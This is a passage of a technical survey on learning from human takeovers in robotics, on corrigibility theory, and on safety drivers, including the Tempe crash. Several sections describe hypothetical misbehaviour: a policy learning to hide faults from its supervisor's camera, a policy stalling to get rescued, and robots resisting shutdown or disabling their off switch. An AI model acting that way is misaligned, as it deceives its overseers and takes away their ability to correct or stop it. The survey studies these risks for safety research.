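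RECAP's gains also depend on the setting. In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to a different VLA on a humanoid that restocks bags of crisps, and they too labelled every correction positive. Success rose from 32% to 42% after one round, then fell to 22% after another. With 50 trials per policy, the rise could easily be chance, but the fall is less likely to be. The researchers suspect that the robot's own attempts had begun to crowd out the demonstrations. They had far less data than Physical Intelligence, with 81 demonstrations and 116 unassisted attempts, of which 75 failed.

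Their robot also placed fewer bags in a row after RECAP. It had previously managed up to four, but now somebody had to reset it after each one. The value function had no information that another bag was waiting, so it rated the moment after a bag reached the shelf more highly than the movement back to the trolley. The return trip therefore got negative labels.

### Giving credit across a takeover

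An outcome label applies to a whole attempt, even when the robot controlled part of it and a human operator controlled the rest. If the robot misses the mug and the operator rescues the attempt, it counts as a success. A value function trained on that attempt learns to assign a high value to a gripper closing beside a mug, even though the success depended on the operator stepping in. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general difficulty as off-policy evaluation, since the data come from old policies and occasional human control, but training requires an estimate of how good the current policy is.

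Conversely, if the operator makes a sensible correction and the robot later drops the mug, a plain outcome label counts against the correction.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, deal with this by splitting each recording wherever control passed between the policy and the human. Their method, HABC, applies the outcome label only to what the policy did after the last takeover. The human's actions serve as examples to copy, and if the attempt succeeds, they also help train an estimate of how quickly the task is progressing.

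This cautious rule prevents the bad grasp from getting credit for the rescue, but it doesn't mark the grasp as bad. If the operator takes over and finishes the task, as operators did in these experiments, there is no later robot control to label. Operators left about half of the failing attempts alone, and those attempts provide the evidence of failure.

HABC also separates two things that a single value mixes together. One part of the critic estimates p, the probability of success from the current state. Another estimates how many steps remain, and learns only from successes. Each gives its own advantage: A_v is positive when success becomes more likely, and A_e is positive when the robot makes faster progress than expected. The weight of a step from a successful attempt is

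g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) A_v + p A_e)

The tanh function keeps g between 0 and 2. Suppose an action, such as a slow regrasp, improves the chance of success but wastes time, with A_v = 1 and A_e = −0.5. When p is 0.2, the task is in danger of failing. The bracket is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and g is about 1.6, so the action counts for more than average. When p is 0.9, the bracket is 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35 and g is about 0.66, so the action counts for less than average because the task is already likely to succeed.

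Fang and colleagues tested HABC with a two-armed robot on three fiddly tasks: zipping a marker into a soft pouch, putting a bottle into a paper bag, and filling a snack bag and pulling its drawstring. Each task started with 200 demonstrations, and each further round added 100 attempts.

| Policy | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| HABC, same budget as the other methods | 60% | 78% | 22% |
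| HABC, best result after further rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

The last row gives the headline figures, but only the middle row can be fairly compared with other methods. The last row also reports the best of several versions of the policy, which probably inflates its figures a little. Still, HABC had the highest success rate on all three tasks at equal budgets. Adding the estimate of remaining steps also shortened successful runs on every task, by 32 to 162 frames.

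No experiment tests the credit rule alone. The nearest comparison is between a version of HABC that estimates only the chance of success and a baseline that discards any robot action whose advantage is too low. These two methods differ in their credit rule, their critic and how they weight actions. The results therefore support the method as a whole, while the case for the credit rule itself rests mainly on reasoning.

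In the later rounds, HABC used its critic to weight the human's actions as well. Their average weight was 0.95 to 1.1, close to the 1 that plain copying would have given them, while the average for the robot's own successful steps was 0.68 to 0.86. Most of the human corrections seem to have been worth copying on this robot, which has simple grippers.

### When the rescue is clumsy

Human corrections are much less reliable on a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics, uses a humanoid with dexterous hands, and each action consists of 50 numbers. An operator in a motion-capture system controls the whole body at once, without feeling what the hands touch. Before a takeover, the robot pauses while the operator looks through a headset and copies its pose as closely as possible. Software then smooths the change of control. Even so, skilled operators often hesitate, pull the hand back, or take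 time to get used to the robot's position.

*ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows. It trains a value function and gives the policy an advantage label, much as RECAP does. It also uses the same penalty of 1 per step, but adds a penalty of 500, the same as for a failed attempt, when the adaptation stage ends.

The timing of the penalty matters because a state's value includes all the rewards still to come. Suppose the operator fumbles for 60 steps and then completes the task in 200. If the penalty comes at the end of the fumbling, the state at the moment of takeover has a value of about −60 − 500 − 200 = −760, while the state where the recovery begins has a value of about −200. If the penalty came at the start of the takeover, the fumbling would have a value of about −260, nearly as good as the recovery.

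The low values also extend to states before the takeover. A robot action that leads from a promising state into one worth −760 gets a negative advantage, so the policy learns from the mistake as well as the rescue. The penalty is meant to separate good behaviour from bad, though using takeovers as a penalty can also affect what a policy learns in other ways.

*ROVE* also changes how the value function handles mixed data. An ordinary value function learns the average outcome from each state, and if half the recorded recoveries are clumsy, the average is low. A mediocre action then looks good by comparison. *ROVE* uses a lopsided training loss instead:

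loss = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²

Here u is the target minus the current estimate, and 1(u < 0) equals 1 when the estimate is too high and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, this gives the average. With τ at 0.9, an estimate that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount.

Suppose that recoveries from some state end with a value of −200 half the time and −700 the other half. The average is −450, but with τ at 0.9 the optimistic estimate settles at −250. An action that leads to an outcome of −400 is 50 better than the average but 150 worse than the optimistic estimate. The estimate can't exceed the best outcome in the data.

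Videos of people doing the same tasks with their own hands give more examples of recovery. They contain no robot actions, so the policy can't copy them, but the value function can learn from them because it needs only images. Without the videos, the value function rated a half-erased whiteboard too highly.

Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, *ROVE*'s success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. Its average success rate was higher than those of versions of RECAP and HG-DAgger on the same robot. HG-DAgger did worse on both tasks than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, and the robot often hesitated, as one would expect when a policy copies an operator who hesitates.

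HandITL addresses the same problem by smoothing the change of control so that the operator has less to adapt to. *ROVE* assumes the first seconds of a takeover will be poor and is designed to keep them out of the policy. The two approaches could be combined.

### Using the spread of corrections

HABC and *ROVE* identify when a human's actions are worth copying. BEE, from Zhao and colleagues at AgiBot, also identifies which parts of an action are worth copying. An operator helping a robot plug in a charger may move one joint almost the same way every time but move another quite differently from run to run. A policy trained to copy both joints equally is also trained to reproduce that variation.

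BEE leaves the VLA's parameters unchanged and trains three main networks around it:

- A small policy adds an adjustment to each action chunk that the VLA proposes.
- A critic predicts how much reward the adjusted chunk will lead to.
- A correction model predicts how a person would change the VLA's proposal. For each dimension of the action, such as one joint at one moment, it gives a mean correction and a spread, σ.

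The small policy looks for adjustments that the critic rates highly, subject to a limit on how far the result may stray from the action the person would probably have chosen:

(1/D) Σ (a_i − â_i)² / σ_i² ≤ ε

Here a is the adjusted action, â is the VLA's proposal plus the predicted correction, and D is the number of dimensions. Suppose there are two dimensions, with spreads of 0.1 and 0.3, and ε is 0.3, the value for charging a phone. If the policy changes only the first dimension, it can move about 0.08 away from the predicted human action, and if it changes only the second, about 0.23. The more people's actions vary in a dimension, the more room the policy has to find something better.

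In practice the policy can break the limit, but it incurs a penalty. Software raises the penalty in states where the policy breaks the limit and lowers it where the policy complies. A further term keeps the adjusted action near the VLA's original action.

For phone charging, the actual corrections varied about three times as much in some joints as in others, and the model's predicted spreads followed the same pattern. Because the formula squares the spread, a joint with one-third the spread is constrained nine times as tightly.

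Zhao and colleagues compared BEE with two other methods that leave the VLA unchanged. DSRL searches for better random numbers to start the VLA's denoising from, and uses no human corrections. Like BEE, RLT adds a small policy and learns from takeovers, but it has no correction model. Every method got 90 episodes for each of the three real tasks and 45 for the simulated one. Each success rate comes from 60 trials without human help.

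| Success rate | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

RLT lowered the success rate on phone charging from 90% to 58.3%. With about three times as much data it reached 96.7%, so it can learn the task, but slowly. One possible cause is a mismatch that Zhao and colleagues point out. During a takeover, RLT stores the human's action in place of the VLA's proposal, so the small policy trains with human actions as its input, but in deployment its input always comes from the VLA. BEE stores both the human's action and the VLA's proposal.

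However, RLT has no public code, and Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version. On phone charging and cloth aligning, the success rate covers only the final, most precise phase, so the 100% excludes picking up the cable and the charger.

BEE still needed a lot of help while it was learning. The share of control steps that a person took over was:

| Human control during training | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) |
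|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLT | 22.5% | 62.1% | 85.3% | 26.2% |
| BEE | 12.2% | 17.0% | 65.3% | 27.4% |

For cloth aligning, the operator controlled the robot for about two-thirds of the training. That is less than with RLT, but closer to a series of demonstrations than to occasional correction.

BEE's most useful experiments remove one part at a time. Without the correction model, the small policy copied raw corrections and did far worse on snack hanging. It did worse still when the correction model was not given the VLA's proposal, because a correction is hard to interpret without the proposal it corrected. Replacing the separate limits for each dimension with a single limit did not change success at phone charging but greatly reduced it at snack hanging. These versions share a robot and a data budget, so they give better evidence than RECAP or HABC that how a method interprets corrections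 can matter a great deal.

The correction model measures how closely corrections agree, but people can share a bad habit, such as tilting the coffee cup as they lower it. The spread of the tilt will then be small, and BEE will hold the policy closely to it. Corrections can also vary because the right one depends on something the cameras don't show, and BEE may then hold the policy too loosely. Zhao and colleagues also note that the predicted spread is less reliable where there are few corrections, and leave tests with several operators to future work.

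### Copying as the common baseline

The clearest shared finding of these experiments is that simply copying the actions shown can make a policy worse. HG-DAgger did worse than the starting policy on both of *ROVE*'s tasks, and a similar method did worse on two of HABC's three tasks. In the BEE experiments, DAgger lowered the success rate on phone charging from 90% to 63.3%.

Yet copying takeovers worked well for Jang and colleagues, for *SOP* and for *Meituan-Robotics-0*. The data may partly explain the difference. Fang and colleagues trained on half demonstrations and half takeovers, with none of the robot's own attempts, and they blame their result on this mixture giving too much weight to the states where people had stepped in. *SOP* included the robot's unassisted runs. On the humanoid, the takeovers themselves were poor. A few dozen inconsistent corrections can also do much more harm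 to a policy that already succeeds 90% of the time than to one that mostly fails. These results show that copying takeovers can damage a working policy, but not that it usually will.

We also can't tell from these results which of the newer methods is best. BEE's 91.2% and HABC's 92% come from different robots and tasks, and BEE's figure is an average that includes two tasks scored only on their last phase. The starting policies' scores ranged from 0% to 90%. RECAP's main measure was successes per hour, which neither BEE nor HABC reports.

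Even baselines with the same name differ. The version of RECAP in the HABC experiments deletes low-scoring actions and gives the policy no advantage label, although the label is the central idea of the original. In the BEE experiments, HIL-SERL scored zero on both tasks where Zhao and colleagues tried it, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time. But HIL-SERL had to learn tasks lasting up to a minute from a few dozen episodes, while BEE started from a VLA already trained on hundreds of demonstrations. The comparison mostly measures the value of a pretrained policy and is weak evidence of which method learns more from a takeover.

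## Whether a policy learns to avoid or depend on takeovers

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, point out that a policy which copies a safety driver's last-moment braking doesn't learn to stay out of danger. RLIF therefore ignores how well the person acts and uses the decision to step in as its only reward:

r = −1 for the step just before a person takes over, and 0 for every other step

Nobody has to write a reward for the task itself, because the policy is penalised for takeovers. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that makes takeovers rare, and it also penalises the earlier actions that led to them. With a reward of −1 for a takeover and a discount of 0.99 per step, a bad grasp that leads to a takeover 10 steps later has a value of about −0.90, while a grasp that leads to none has a value of 0. The person's actions also go into the training data, but the policy doesn't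 have to copy them.

This works only if takeovers tend to follow bad actions. Luo and colleagues model the supervisor like this:

P(takeover) = β if Q(s, a_H) > Q(s, a_R) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a_R is the robot's action, a_H is what the person would do instead, and Q is the person's judgement of how well each would turn out. The tolerance δ allows for small faults. Because β is about 0.95, the person occasionally misses a mistake or steps in for no reason. The model separates judgement from skill because people can often see that a robot is going wrong without being able to do the task well themselves.

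In simulation, computed experts of varying skill played the supervisor. These are the scores with the weakest experts, where 100 is perfect success for the pen and the level of a good reference policy for the other two tasks:

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random takeovers | RLIF, takeovers by the rule above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 64.0 |
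| Walking on two legs | about 20 | 11.9 | 19.1 | 102.9 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25.2 | 75.1 | 108.0 |

A supervisor who scores 20 at walking can thus train a policy that scores above 100. But in that experiment the supervisor judged walking almost perfectly. When Luo and colleagues replaced the judge with one trained on data from a mediocre policy, the score fell to 66.8. With data from a poor policy, it fell to 33.6. They also prove a bound on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best one. This bound depends on the supervisor's skill or judgement, whichever is better, while their bound for DAgger depends on skill alone. The proof assumes the supervisor follows the rule above.

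Real people seem to time their takeovers well enough, at least on simple tasks. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres while an operator used a 3D mouse to take over. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, it succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds.

### Faults the supervisor cannot see

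In both of those tasks a person can easily see whether the robot has succeeded. Suppose instead that an arm is packing glasses and sometimes grips one so hard that it cracks. If the crack faces the operator's camera, the operator takes over and the reward is −1. If it faces away, the reward is 0. The policy can avoid the penalty by gripping more gently or by turning the glass so that the crack faces away. Both earn the same reward, so the policy will learn whichever it finds first. It can learn to hide cracks without any intention to deceive, because the reward measures only what the operator noticed.

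For robots, this is an inference from the reward rule. Luo and colleagues didn't test a supervisor with a blind spot, though their experiment with poor judges comes close. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites related evidence from language models, where training on human ratings can lead to work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

One response is to require more than obedience from a policy. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a condition from Carey and Everitt that requires a policy to ensure that a shutdown command arrives whenever continuing would do more harm than good. A policy that turns the cracked glass away fails this condition, even if it obeys every command it receives.

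### Takeovers that the policy should ignore

A takeover may also be unrelated to how well the robot is working. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them inside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, although nobody wanted that.

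Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for putting a box on the far shelf and 0.6 for putting it on the near one. To reach the far shelf, it must go through a doorway, and on half of those trips somebody needs the doorway and makes the robot turn back, so it gets no reward. The average reward for setting out for the far shelf is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is less than 0.6, so a robot that learns from these averages will switch to the near shelf.

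Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate the value Q of each action in each state. After every step they move the estimate towards a target:

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, b), over all actions b

In Sarsa's target, a′ is the action the robot carried out next, even if a person forced it. In the doorway, going on is worth 1 and turning back is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Sarsa values the trip to the far shelf at 0.5 because it averages over what happened. Q-learning values the trip at 1 because it uses the best available action, so it still ranks the far shelf first. Sarsa is an on-policy method, meaning that it evaluates the behaviour the robot follows, including interruptions. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one way of behaving while the robot follows another.

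Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy eventually chooses actions as though it will never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa in general is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which draws the next action a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the forced action. BEE's critic does something similar, whereas RECAP's value function is closer to ordinary Sarsa because it learns from recorded outcomes, including takeovers.

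These are theorems about small, idealised problems, and their conditions are demanding:

- The robot must have a finite table of states and try every action in each of them infinitely often. After three trips towards the far shelf, there is a one-in-eight chance that people have stopped all three, and the table then contains nothing about what lies beyond the doorway.
- To leave room for exploration, the stop button must sometimes fail early in training. One schedule in the proof lets a press fail with probability c/log t at step t, with c at most 1. At c = 1, that is about 14% after 1,000 steps and still 7% after a million. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration.
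- An interruption must count as a change in the robot's action. If someone lifts the robot out of the doorway while its log still records "go on", Q-learning will value going on at 0.5 and choose the near shelf too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of toy test environments, makes the same distinction between overriding an agent's action and holding it in place.

None of the proofs covers a neural network trained on a limited number of runs. A network has no separate entry for each state, so when takeovers make some states rare in the data, it generalises to them from others. An off-policy method may still be less biased by takeovers than an on-policy one, but no theorem guarantees this. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without a table of values, can be safely interruptible.

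They also assume that the reward is already correct, so the robot has nothing to learn from interruptions. RLIF assumes the opposite. In the doorway example, it would give the far shelf an average penalty of 0.5 per trip and the near shelf none, and its off-policy algorithm would not help, because the penalty is part of the reward. The robot learns the right lesson from this penalty if the doorway is dangerous, but it should have ignored the interruption if the doorway is merely busy. The takeover alone isn't enough to tell which is the case.

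### Why an uncertain robot accepts correction

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) contrasts making an agent indifferent to correction with making it uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study the second approach in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, and only the person knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

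In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. The method of updating a robot's objective from a push starts from the same idea.

The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[p(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where p(U) is the probability that the person allows the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of U, waiting is best only when the person makes no mistakes.

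For a person who does make mistakes, and a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[p′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here p′ measures how sharply the person's approval rises with the value of the action, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term shrinks as the robot becomes certain or the person becomes less discerning. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to switch it off.

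### Learning uses up the uncertainty

Each time a person allows or stops an action, the robot learns something about U. Suppose the action is worth 10 if good and −20 if bad, and the robot starts out 80% sure that it is good. The person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently each time. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the action is good by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

| Approvals so far | Belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
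|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 9.2 | 8.7 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 99.7% | 9.9 | 9.0 | 0.6% |

The robot waits for the person the first time. After one approval, it does better by acting without them. After two refusals in a row, it would drop the action without asking again. In both cases the person is as reliable as before, but the robot has learned enough from them that it no longer has a reason to wait.

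In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot learning a person's objective, with 10 actions and 10 features. The robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best ones available. They also prove that an ideal learner of this kind always does at least as well as a robot that obeys every order. If the robot has learned the right objective, the person is no worse off when it defers less.

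The dispute is about what happens when the robot has learned the wrong objective. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a more extreme case, in which a programmer's sign error affects 10% of robots. Half of those faulty robots ignore an instruction to shut down and cause a loss of 50. This happens in 5% of all games, for an average loss of 2.5. Since no game can earn more than 2, the robot is not worth running, whatever the person does. More evidence doesn't help, because the faulty robot interprets all of it with the same error.

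A robot that expects to learn the objective by watching people may do better to avoid being switched off now, finish learning and then act on its own conclusions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection against Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of the problem. The person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and they note that with other sources the robot might disable its switch first and learn afterwards.

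Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Milli and colleagues would have robots err on the side of obedience. In their simulations, extra, irrelevant features made a robot more obedient, so they recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.
- Carey suggests a shutdown command that overrides the robot's reasoning. In his game this raises the best average result to 0.9, but the losses return if the robot can take a route on which the command is unavailable.
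- Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks deference above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward can satisfy all five of the usual conditions for accepting correction.

Garber and colleagues also show that a robot can sometimes do better by not asking, even when the person never errs and the robot has the right model. In their example, the robot can see which version of a computer's operating system a piece of code suits, but only the person knows which version is installed. Always asking before running the code earns 1 on average, while asking only about code for the newer version and running the rest without asking earns 1.75. They prove that a robot that observes everything the person observes never needs to ask.

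These results are all theorems or toy games that describe what an ideal planner would do. Most of today's robot policies don't calculate the value of keeping an off switch. A policy trained by behavioural cloning doesn't, so it can't get that calculation wrong, but it also has no reason to defer to a human.

### Depending on the rescue

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that don't learn to "prevent (or seek!)" interruption. A robot can learn to seek takeovers if rescued runs count as successes. Suppose it plugs in a cable on 60% of its attempts, but whenever it stalls, an operator takes over and finishes the job. Stalling then has a value of 1 and trying has a value of 0.6, so a learner that estimates values from observed outcomes will come to prefer stalling.

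Q-learning can avoid this if the robot can perform the rescue itself, because it then learns those movements as its own actions. If the operator reaches in by hand, the robot has no such actions, and Q-learning will also teach the policy to stall. RLIF's penalty discourages dependence, but imperfectly. It subtracts 1 from the reward for each takeover, however long the person stays in control, so three brief takeovers are penalised more than one that lasts for the rest of the run. A policy could therefore reduce its penalty by failing early and completely. This too is inferred from the reward, and RLIF's takeovers were meant to last only a few steps.

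Human help also inflates test scores, a simpler effect that researchers have measured. In the ring task of Hoque and colleagues, policies trained with HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger both had perfect scores when a person could help. Both often failed alone, and HG-DAgger's failed more. Testing only with help would have hidden this difference. The results don't show that the policies had learned to seek help, since nothing in their training rewarded them for it.

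If a policy succeeds alone with probability p, and a person rescues a share r of its failures, the supervised success rate is

S = p + (1 − p) r

Suppose a policy succeeds without help at rate p, and takeovers rescue a fraction r of the runs that would otherwise fail. The overall success rate S is 0.96 both for a policy with p = 0.6 and r = 0.9 and for one with p = 0.9 and r = 0.6. Without takeovers, the first policy fails four times as often as the second.

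A fair test therefore lets the policy run without help until it succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Where that is unsafe, a person can stand by to stop the robot, and researchers can count every stop as a failure, as Jang and colleagues did with takeovers. An operator who stops the robot unnecessarily will make the policy look somewhat worse than it is, but that is usually a safer mistake than counting rescues as successes.

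## Safety drivers and remote operators of self-driving cars

A car in moving traffic often can't stop and wait for help, so companies that test self-driving software on public roads have relied on safety drivers, who are responsible for taking control when the software makes a mistake. Safety drivers work whole shifts among real road users and may go days without seeing a serious mistake, whereas the HG-DAgger experiment needed someone to take over only on short runs past simulated obstacles.

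### Who can step in, and how

The person supervising the car isn't always at the wheel, or even in the car.

| Arrangement | What the person can do | What limits their speed | What a policy could learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver at the wheel | Steer, brake and accelerate | Attention and reaction time | The driver's actions, as in HG-DAgger |
| Monitor in the passenger seat | Warn the driver, take notes, perhaps trigger a stop | The time to speak and for the driver to respond | Notes that explain a recording |
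| Monitor in a chase car | Watch from behind and call for a stop or for help | A partial view, plus any radio or network delay | When the driving looked wrong, but not what to do instead |
| Remote driver | Steer and brake over a network | Reaction time plus network delay | The driver's actions, recorded with that delay |
| Remote assistant | Answer a question or suggest a route | The time needed to understand the scene | The answer, attached to that scene |
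| Owner using driver assistance | Everything a test driver can do | Attention and reaction time, without a test driver's training | The owner's actions, if the manufacturer collects them |

The last column shows what a recording could offer once someone has selected it and trained the policy on it.

A remote driver steers a car much as an operator teleoperates a robot arm. If video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the driver and commands take 0.1 seconds to get back, a car going 45 miles per hour travels about six metres in those 0.3 seconds, not counting the driver's reaction time.

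A remote assistant advises the driving software but doesn't steer the car. If the car has stopped behind a delivery van, for example, it can send the assistant a question about whether to cross the centre line. The assistant looks at the camera images and agrees, but the software still chooses the path and has to brake for oncoming traffic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes its remote staff as advisers of this kind. This works only when the car has time to wait. If a child runs into the road, there is no time for a question, so the software has to respond on its own.

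Private owners have the same controls as a test driver but a less clearly defined job. In the industry's standard classification, a Level 2 system can steer and brake, but the owner must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the owner may do something else until the car requests a takeover. A Level 4 car can drive itself without a human on standby, but only in the areas and conditions it was designed for.

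### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, and one operator sat at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and video:

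| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The label becomes "bicycle", predicted to stay out of the SUV's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", partly in the SUV's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
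| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, now fully in the SUV's path; the software suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The sensors had picked up the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its label for her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators had often seen people do it.

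Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no signal that the delay had begun. If the maximum braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the car would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's.

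An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late to prevent the crash. The SUV was then about 22 metres from the pedestrian and needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking, which left almost no time to react. A driver who responded quickly to the alert could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but only someone already watching the road could have stopped in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

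The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On her first lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the car alerted the safety driver that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could therefore take over fairly quickly when alerted, but the emergency design depended on her doing so without an alert.

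#### What the company did and didn't check

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of measures to keep them attentive. It listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's limited oversight of testing as further factors. Uber banned phones and trained operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. It also had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video.

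Those occasional checks had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's self-driving cars carried two people. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made the notes quicker to enter, but the operator now had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her to notice where she was looking.

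When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it put two people in each car again. A new camera system alerted the operator and a supervisor whenever the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The company also limited its tests to 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop, which gave the operators more time to react.

### How long a takeover takes

Researchers measure takeover time from a sign that the driver needs to take over, such as an alert or a visible hazard, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In between, the driver has to notice the sign, understand the situation, choose a response and move their hands and feet into position.

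Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies containing 520 mean or median takeover times. They compared conditions within each study, looked for patterns across studies, and fitted a statistical model that used both kinds of evidence. All three approaches linked shorter takeover times with:

- a more urgent situation;
- no handheld device and no visual side task;
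- an earlier takeover in the same experiment;
- an alert that drivers could hear or feel, compared with a purely visual alert or none.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. It also reports no consistent effect of age.

Much of that range reflects how long people thought they had, so 2.72 seconds should not be treated as a fixed property of people. In one experiment, people braked 0.87 seconds after seeing a bright red stop sign, while in another they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average. The second group could surely have acted sooner but had no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation.

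Average takeover times also don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and those drivers matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. The distribution has a long tail of slow takeovers, so a warning that gives the average driver enough time will be too short for many others. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* adds that takeover times can differ between people even when they are doing the same side task.

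Almost all the studies in the meta-analysis used driving simulators, so the results may not carry over to real roads. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. If most of those drivers were test drivers already watching the road, we would expect about that time, and we could infer little from it about an owner who is reading email.

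#### Regaining control after the first touch

Takeover time ends when the driver first acts, but the car may not be under proper control for several more seconds. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, although one driver took 21.2 seconds to regain control after pressing the button. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car would travel about 210 metres in the combined average time.

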